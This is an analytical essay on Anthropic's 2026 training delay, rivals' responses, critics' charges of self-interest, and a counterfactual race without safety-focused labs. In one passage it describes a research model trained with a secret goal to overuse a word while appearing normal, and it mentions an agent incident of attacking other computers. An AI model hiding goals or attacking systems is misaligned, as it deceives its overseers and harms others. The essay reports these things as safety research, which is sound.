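Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, as Tech Trenches points out, and the company decides for itself what counts as safety work. But Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed a new model by more than a month to prevent theft. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, so the sceptical essay accepts that there was some delay.

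### What OpenAI and Google did in the same weeks

The prospectus also moves the starting date for judging rivals' reactions to October 26, when Anthropic filed it. Competitors who read it had known about a delay for five weeks when Amodei's essay appeared.

A few hours after the essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement signed by Altman and Brockman that calls for limits on how smart AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve, and labs would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. OpenAI also argues that standards must be shared so that more careful companies don't fall behind.

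OpenAI proposes tracking progress with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options, so lower is better. But the result depends on the text and on how a lab divides it into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

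The statement has no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI also didn't announce a delay to match Anthropic's. The timing suggests a reply to Amodei, but Altman had written more than three weeks earlier, in early November, that the need for human control "should ultimately constrain AI progress".

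Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on November 18 and said that it ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. Google can't have built Neon in response to Amodei's essay, which came out 12 days later, or to the prospectus, which came out only 23 days earlier, although some observers contrasted the launch with Anthropic's caution. Neon's usage reportedly grew after the launch, but the data are limited, and customers tend to try a good new model whatever other labs are doing. Whether Google exploits the delay will become clear in 2027, when Anthropic's next model is late.

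### The charge of self-interest

Critics have offered three less flattering explanations for the calls to slow down. The oldest is that Anthropic wants rules that protect it from competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "regulatory capture", or getting rules written to suit the firms those rules are supposed to restrain. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging Anthropic's leaders to be sincere.

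Even if Amodei is sincere, his proposed law could benefit some labs more than others. It would apply only to labs at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. But a lab trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for audits and resident evaluators out of much smaller revenues, which favours the incumbents. The waiting period would instead help followers catch up, because it restricts the use of significantly more powerful new models and so would hurt the leaders most. A company interested only in protecting its position would propose the audits without the waiting period.

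Anthropic's lobbying gives the critics stronger evidence. A draft bill it had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy lead promised to revise the part on state law, and Amodei's November essay says states should be free to go further than federal law. The essay and the draft were six weeks apart, and the difference could reflect a change of policy under criticism as easily as hypocrisy.

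The second explanation is publicity. Tech Trenches traces such warnings to 2019, when Amodei led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2, and notes that each of Anthropic's 2026 warnings came close to a product launch or fundraising event. This timing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company with 15 evenly spaced launches and financing events a year is within ten days of one of them on 86 percent of all days. The share price isn't strong evidence either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the November essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its indexes.

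The third is that weak security forced the delay and Anthropic presented the delay as a matter of principle. Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident prompted it, but a company that has just fixed 18,000 security problems had good commercial reasons to wait before creating something very valuable to steal. This seems the most plausible of the three explanations. It is also the least damaging, because a lab that delays training until it can protect the result is doing what a safety policy should require. But this explanation also means that a purely commercial lab might have waited too.

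### How often rivals followed

| What a lab held back | How long | What rivals did | Because of the restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI, 2019 | 9 months | Others copied it, and Google published a larger model | Unlikely |
| LaMDA, Google, from 2021 | About 2 years | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | Google's absence helped it succeed |
| First Claude, Anthropic, 2022 | Over 6 months | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | No, the decision was private |
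| Mythos, Anthropic, 2026 | 4 months | DeepSeek released V4 | Unlikely |
| Some training and tests, OpenAI and Anthropic, summer 2026 | Weeks | Each paused | Unlikely, since each had had an accident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI, 2026 | Past its planned October release | Google and Anthropic released new models | Unlikely |
| Next model's pretraining, Anthropic, 2026 | At least 6 weeks | OpenAI called for shared limits but announced no delay | Too early to tell |

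In these seven cases, no rival clearly held back a model because another lab had. In one case, Google's, a rival clearly gained. In most of the others, rivals carried on with what they were already doing. The only thing they matched promptly was the promise to admit evaluators, which makes them less secretive but takes little time.

Three of the seven cases are weak evidence, because the first Claude was kept secret, the summer pauses had their own causes, and the latest delay is too recent to judge. The other four are a small sample. Even if rivals followed restraint half the time, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that they would fail to do so in all four cases. Partial responses could also have gone unnoticed, because a lab that spends an extra two weeks on testing doesn't usually announce it.

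The cases aren't a fair sample of restraint either. Labs have mostly held back when they had little to lose, when they had just had an accident, or for a few months at most. In Gan's main example, a small cut by one of three labs has no effect on the other two, so even if that model were exactly right, holding back for six weeks might produce no visible reaction. No leading lab has stopped for a year, so we can't learn from these episodes how rivals would respond if one did.

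## What a race without safety-focused labs would probably look like

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls building them "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", Anthropic would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety. Selling models is part of the plan because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

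Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not the lab takes part.
2. If the lab stayed out, a developer that cares less about safety would take its place.
3. The lab needs frontier models to do its most useful safety work and to influence others.
4. Its safety work and influence lower the risk by more than its racing raises it.
5. It stays careful even when caution threatens its position.

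### Is powerful AI coming regardless?

One lab's absence would almost certainly not have stopped AI. A commenter in an online forum describes the labs as middlemen between investors who want AI and researchers who want to be paid for building it. If one lab disappears, investors can fund the others. That is a reason to think nobody can prevent powerful AI, but people might still be able to delay it.

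The premise that AI is coming regardless is also weaker for the labs together than for each lab alone. Suppose three labs each continue because the other two would. Each is right about its rivals, but whether AI arrives still depends on what all three do. Amodei replies that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes labs can build it safely. In January he had agreed with Hassabis that he would support a pause if all his rivals were sure to join. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he still holds that view. If he doesn't, powerful AI is coming partly because the people building it want it to.

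Some critics in a forum discussion think a halt would be easier with fewer labs, because governments or the public would have fewer companies to stop. Others in the discussion doubt this, since if Anthropic's customers and investors had gone to OpenAI, there would be one larger company to stop instead of two smaller ones.

Whether a third lab makes a halt less likely also depends on how willing that lab is to stop. Suppose two commercial labs each have an independent 80 percent chance of accepting a halt, so that both accept 64 percent of the time. Adding a third commercial lab with the same odds lowers the chance that all of them accept to 51 percent, while adding a safety-focused lab that is certain to accept leaves it at 64 percent.

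People disagree about whether Anthropic would accept a limit if that meant losing its position in the race. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there and resigned after almost two years, worries in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company distrusts its competitors too much to do so.

The number of labs was not the main obstacle to pacing AI development in September 2026. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company endorsed Amodei's first essay on pacing within 48 hours, and that the US president called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72. The endorsements were easy to give, though, because they didn't commit any of the companies to stopping anything.

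### Would a less careful lab have taken its place?

Defenders of Anthropic often complain that critics compare it with having no lab in its place. If a commercial lab would have taken its place anyway, Anthropic's speed adds little to the race. That is correct, but it leaves open how likely a replacement has to be for their argument to hold.

Gan's model gives a rough answer if we consider only the pace of research. The risk with the safety-focused lab lies somewhere between the risk with a commercial replacement and the risk with no third lab, so there is a chance of replacement at which the lab's presence makes no difference. These are the break-even chances worked out from Gan's results:

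| Share of computing power the lab puts into capability research | Chance of replacement needed for its presence to lower risk |
|---|---|
| 50%, like its rivals | No chance is high enough |
| 10% | 63–68% |
| 5% | 47–55% |
| 0.06% | 5–18% |

The ranges reflect how much danger an extra lab adds by itself. A lab that barely races is worth having even if another lab would be unlikely to take its place in its absence. A lab that races moderately is worth having only if a replacement is more likely than not, or if it does good in some other way.

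It is less certain than Anthropic's defenders tend to assume that another lab would have fully replaced it. Meta and xAI both had plenty of money and chips, yet Alberto described the frontier in September 2026 as dominated by two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta and xAI might not have reached the frontier in a world without Anthropic either. Customers would still have bought AI, probably from OpenAI or Google, so the industry would have had much the same resources in fewer hands. That arrangement is safer in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

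### Does the lab need to be at the frontier?

In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was working on a version of Claude whose secret goal was to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing to answer questions normally. He wanted to find out whether standard safety training would remove the deception. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, Anthropic believed that leading on safety required building advanced models as well as writing papers.

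Amodei has since weakened this premise for the early years by arguing that alignment researchers could learn little from the models of 2023. If he is right, Anthropic learned less from having a frontier model in 2023 than its strategy implied. The company could answer that it had to be near the frontier then to have the staff, chips and revenue to study today's models.

Outside researchers can now do a version of the paperclip experiment because they can download and retrain models that are perhaps eight months behind the best. They can't do the same with unreleased models, or watch a frontier model change during training. So some safety research needs a frontier lab, but that isn't a reason for the lab to be in the lead. Amodei answered criticism from the policy specialist Nathan Calvin in October. One of Calvin's complaints is about Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second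 place", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Yet Amodei himself writes that a lab that is behind can still encourage others to be careful, though with less force.

### Does the good outweigh the racing?

Zarkesh credits Anthropic with alignment research, precedents on safety and transparency, and work on regulation and public awareness, but he finds its overall effect hard to justify. He thinks Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on AI that improves itself, and by giving Chinese developers better models for distillation (training one model on another's answers). The distillation argument is the weakest, because without Claude those developers could have trained on more of OpenAI's answers.

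Safety research may also do less good than it seems, because it doesn't make careless labs any safer if they ignore it. One forum writer argues that without regulation, careful labs will adopt new safeguards and slow down, while careless ones will skip them and take the lead. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs use better safety research to go faster.

The objection is strongest for safeguards that take extra time or computing power. Labs readily adopt methods that also improve the product, such as training on human feedback. If careless labs ignore the more demanding safeguards, the remedy is to make them compulsory, as the forum writer concludes.

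### Does it stay careful?

Anyone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Zarkesh believes this reasoning gradually made it easier for the company to compromise. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He adds that Anthropic's staff have a motive to think badly of their competitors, since the more they trust OpenAI, the harder it is to justify racing.

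The writer Scott Alexander defends a version of the strategy. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause but doubts it will happen. His fallback is for careful labs to build powerful AI early and use their lead to make it safe. This plan would work less well if those labs stopped alone or their most worried staff resigned. Mowshowitz replies that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

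Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the plan amounts to saying "we are the good guys" and should therefore accelerate. He thinks it is the same in practice as the openly nationalist case for racing. His objection matters because a careless lab could say the same thing. Premise 5 needs better evidence than a lab's belief in its own good intentions, such as a delay that hurts the lab and that outsiders can verify.

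A lab also has an option between racing and leaving. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a lab could stop its capability research, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else paused. It would keep its people and at least some of its income. Irving acknowledges that the lab would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and that companies don't usually act on evidence like that. Still, the proposal shows that one can make a good case for having a safety-focused lab without arguing that it should race.

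### The frontier without Anthropic

Nobody has seen a race without safety-focused labs, so any description of one is an inference. The simplest version is today's race without Anthropic. OpenAI would probably lead, followed by Google, with Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers further back.

With such a large lead, OpenAI would gain less from another month's head start, so it would probably feel less pressure to hurry. Google is a partial precedent, since it held back LaMDA while it had no close rival in chatbots. But OpenAI, unlike Google at the time, has to raise money from investors who expect growth, so it might still hurry almost as much to meet its own deadlines.

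Without Anthropic, the industry's total spending would also fall by less than Anthropic's share of it. If Anthropic accounts for 30 percent of what frontier labs spend, and two thirds of that would have gone to its rivals, total spending would be 10 percent lower. The race would probably be slower, but by months rather than many years.

If another lab had fully replaced Anthropic, the pace would be about the same. It might be slightly faster, since a commercial lab would have had less reason to hold back a model like Mythos for four months.

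### Which safety work would survive

Commercially driven labs would go on doing the safety work that customers can see. They would do much less of the rest:

| Work | Does it pay a commercial lab? | Likely level without safety-focused labs |
|---|---|---|
| Making models follow instructions | Yes, users notice at once | About the same |
| Reliability | Yes | About the same |
| Refusing embarrassing requests | Usually | Slightly lower, and uneven |
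| Security against theft | Partly, because the lab protects its lead but the public bears much of the danger | Lower against the most capable attackers |
| Research on loss of control | Little, until failures reach customers | Much lower, and later |
| Publishing unwelcome findings | Rarely, unless the law requires it | Close to the legal minimum |

Mowshowitz considers it obvious that major labs would test their models before release and, by now, that they would have outsiders test them too. He is probably right about the leading American labs, though DeepSeek has released capable models without reporting any tests for the most dangerous abilities. He also points out that tests need not constrain a lab. A commercial lab has more reason to look for faults that would annoy its customers than for one that would force it to withdraw the model.

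Legal liability would fill only some of this gap. Both Amodei and Mowshowitz want to keep it but think it isn't enough by itself.

Safety research that no customer pays for can also become profitable later. A company won't buy an agent that attacks other people's computers, so after the Hugging Face incident every lab that sells agents had a commercial reason to study how to control them. Hubinger was studying deliberate deception three years earlier, when no customer had asked for it. Commercial labs would probably have begun much of this research after an accident made it profitable. The delay would matter most for dangers that do serious damage without warning.

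Labs have the least commercial incentive to publish bad news about themselves. Mowshowitz finds the risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and occasionally Google useful partly because they contain things that embarrass the labs. There is some evidence that commercial pressure discourages such candour. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, accused OpenAI in an internal message of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging the publication of research on AI's negative effects. This is one person's allegation, reported second-hand, and it concerns economics, not loss of control.

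Laws can require reports, but a reluctant company can write an uninformative one. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and his doubt extends to the other labs. Anthropic complied with California's law by writing a separate framework that is weaker than its own policy.

### What outsiders could do

Universities, non-profits and government institutes would continue some of the safety research. They can study the inner workings of downloadable models, try to break the safeguards of commercial models, write test questions and develop theory. This work depends on safety-focused labs only where it builds on what they have published.

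Outsiders couldn't examine unreleased models, training methods or records of internal incidents unless a lab allowed it or a government required it. OpenAI has given outsiders such access, so some would still exist without Anthropic. But critics now hold OpenAI to the standard of employee-like access that Anthropic set, and without that comparison the access would probably be more limited.

Outsiders also need money, and some of it comes from the labs and people close to them. Anthropic recently gave 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, one of the costly choices on Amodei's list. If that means 5 percent of the whole company, the gift was worth more than $50 billion at the shares' initial trading price, though the fund might not spend it on AI safety. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out, however, that the evaluator METR gets part of its funding from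 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Holden Karnofsky co-founded before he joined Anthropic. Without Anthropic, there might be fewer evaluators, but people would have less reason to doubt their independence.

### Who would warn the public and support new laws

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his stock options vested. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*.

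People had left AI labs with warnings before, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time, important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. One of them, Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

Warnings about AI's dangers would continue without safety-focused labs. Two pioneers of neural networks have given such warnings from elsewhere, Geoffrey Hinton after leaving Google and Yoshua Bengio while working at a university. But current employees would probably speak less freely at a company without a safety focus, so more of the warnings would come from people who had left and no longer knew what the newest models could do.

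The effect on law is harder to judge. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic and many other safety advocates had concentrated on transparency laws, limits on chip exports and collecting data on AI's effects on jobs. He admitted that these measures were not enough but said they "felt like all that was possible". Without Anthropic, such laws would have lacked an influential supporter, but legislators might have heard stronger proposals from advocates with no company to protect. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's leaked draft bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

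Anthropic's products also changed the politics. Amodei thinks Mythos made the risks undeniable by showing how well a model could find security weaknesses. Another lab would have built something similar, but probably later, and it might have said less about the danger. So a safety-focused lab may bring regulation forward partly by developing risky capabilities sooner.

### The three versions compared

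The table compares each imagined world with the actual one at the end of 2026. The confidence ratings are judgements:

| Without Anthropic | Pace | Total safety effort | Chance of strong regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: nobody takes its place | Slower (moderate confidence) | Lower (moderate) | Could go either way (low) |
| Replacement: a commercial lab takes its place | About the same or slightly faster (moderate) | Lower (fairly high) | Slightly lower (low) |
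| Dispersal: its people work at commercial labs | Perhaps slightly slower (low) | Slightly lower (low) | Slightly lower (low) |

If Anthropic were removed from the race, each remaining lab would be under less competitive pressure and might spend more on safety, but probably not enough to replace everything Anthropic does. A slower race would give legislators more time, which might make up for losing Anthropic as an advocate.

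Dispersal, with safety-focused researchers spread across other labs, is the hardest scenario to judge. Researchers at Google would have had more computing power than a start-up could offer, and could have argued for caution inside a larger company, but their work would have depended on executives with other priorities. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, no longer exists. Landymore reports that a former member complained that the company put "newer, shinier products" ahead of users' safety. However, Google DeepMind has kept a serious safety programme going inside a company whose main business is advertising. Dispersal would also have strengthened other labs' capability research, so its effect on the pace of AI development is very uncertain.

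The losses would be much larger if OpenAI and DeepMind had also been ordinary companies from the start. Those two labs and Anthropic published nine tenths of the safety papers in the Future of Life Institute's count. The race would probably have started later, with far less safety research done beforehand.

### What people close to the question believe

Nobody seems to have surveyed safety researchers on whether such labs help, so it isn't known how common any of the following opinions is.

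In one forum discussion, people rated AI companies by the harm each dollar they spend does to humanity's future. One commenter's middle guess was −100 for an average company and −75 for Anthropic. He thought Anthropic made things worse by adding competition, but that a superintelligence it controlled would be a little less likely to kill everyone. He also saw a significant chance, though less than 50%, that Anthropic was the worst company of all, because its safety work might reassure people and prevent good regulation. Another commenter thought every lab's rating was negative and Anthropic's was worse than OpenAI's, because Anthropic persuades people who care about the risk to join the race.

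The commenter's verdict on Anthropic depends on premise 2, about who would have taken the lab's place, as well as on these numbers. A dollar at −75 makes the world better off if it replaces one at −100, but worse off if it is new money. On his middle guess, Anthropic does good overall only if more than 75 cents of every dollar it spends would otherwise have gone to an average company.

Another forum writer's answer also depends on who would be left at the frontier. He has become less negative about Anthropic over time and now thinks creating it was a good choice, though he thinks creating OpenAI was a mistake. He doesn't think people would be safer if OpenAI took over Anthropic, because other companies would keep racing and he trusts OpenAI's leaders less. He does think people would be safer if Alphabet took over both, because that would ease the race substantially and Google has less commercial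 need to hurry.

Zarkesh moved in the opposite direction. He joined Anthropic because he believed in its founding premise, and left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with the company in it. His doubts are about premises 4 and 5, which concern whether the lab does more good than harm and whether it stays careful. He still thinks Anthropic could do a lot of good if it learned to trust its competitors enough to agree on a common pace.

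Coxon's charge that neither lab acts responsibly is also about premise 5. The resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, addresses it more vaguely, saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". But Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he was proud of his work there, and his letter doesn't say that the company does more harm than good. Neither people who resign nor those who stay are a fair sample of staff, since those who stay have money and friendships to lose.

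A Mint columnist asks in *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* why an explosion in AI capability would be any safer if it started at Anthropic. The answer depends on how hard alignment is, which the five premises leave out. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could be the best of the available labs and still fall far short of what is needed. Which lab gets there first matters a great deal if ordinary care and good engineering are enough to solve alignment. But if no lab can solve it in the time available, a careful winner is hardly safer than a careless one, and the main thing a safety-focused lab can change is how much time is left.

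Two forum commenters disagreed about whether a safety-focused lab's spending on alignment makes up for its spending on capabilities. One guessed that the world spends $200 billion on capabilities and $0.1 billion on alignment. A lab that raised those totals to $210 billion and $1 billion would increase capabilities spending by 5 percent and alignment spending tenfold, and he thought this was very unlikely to cause an extinction that would otherwise have been avoided. The other replied that more than 20 years of alignment research had produced no breakthrough that the whole field recognised. He expected more alignment spending to achieve little, and saw more hope in anything that delays powerful AI.
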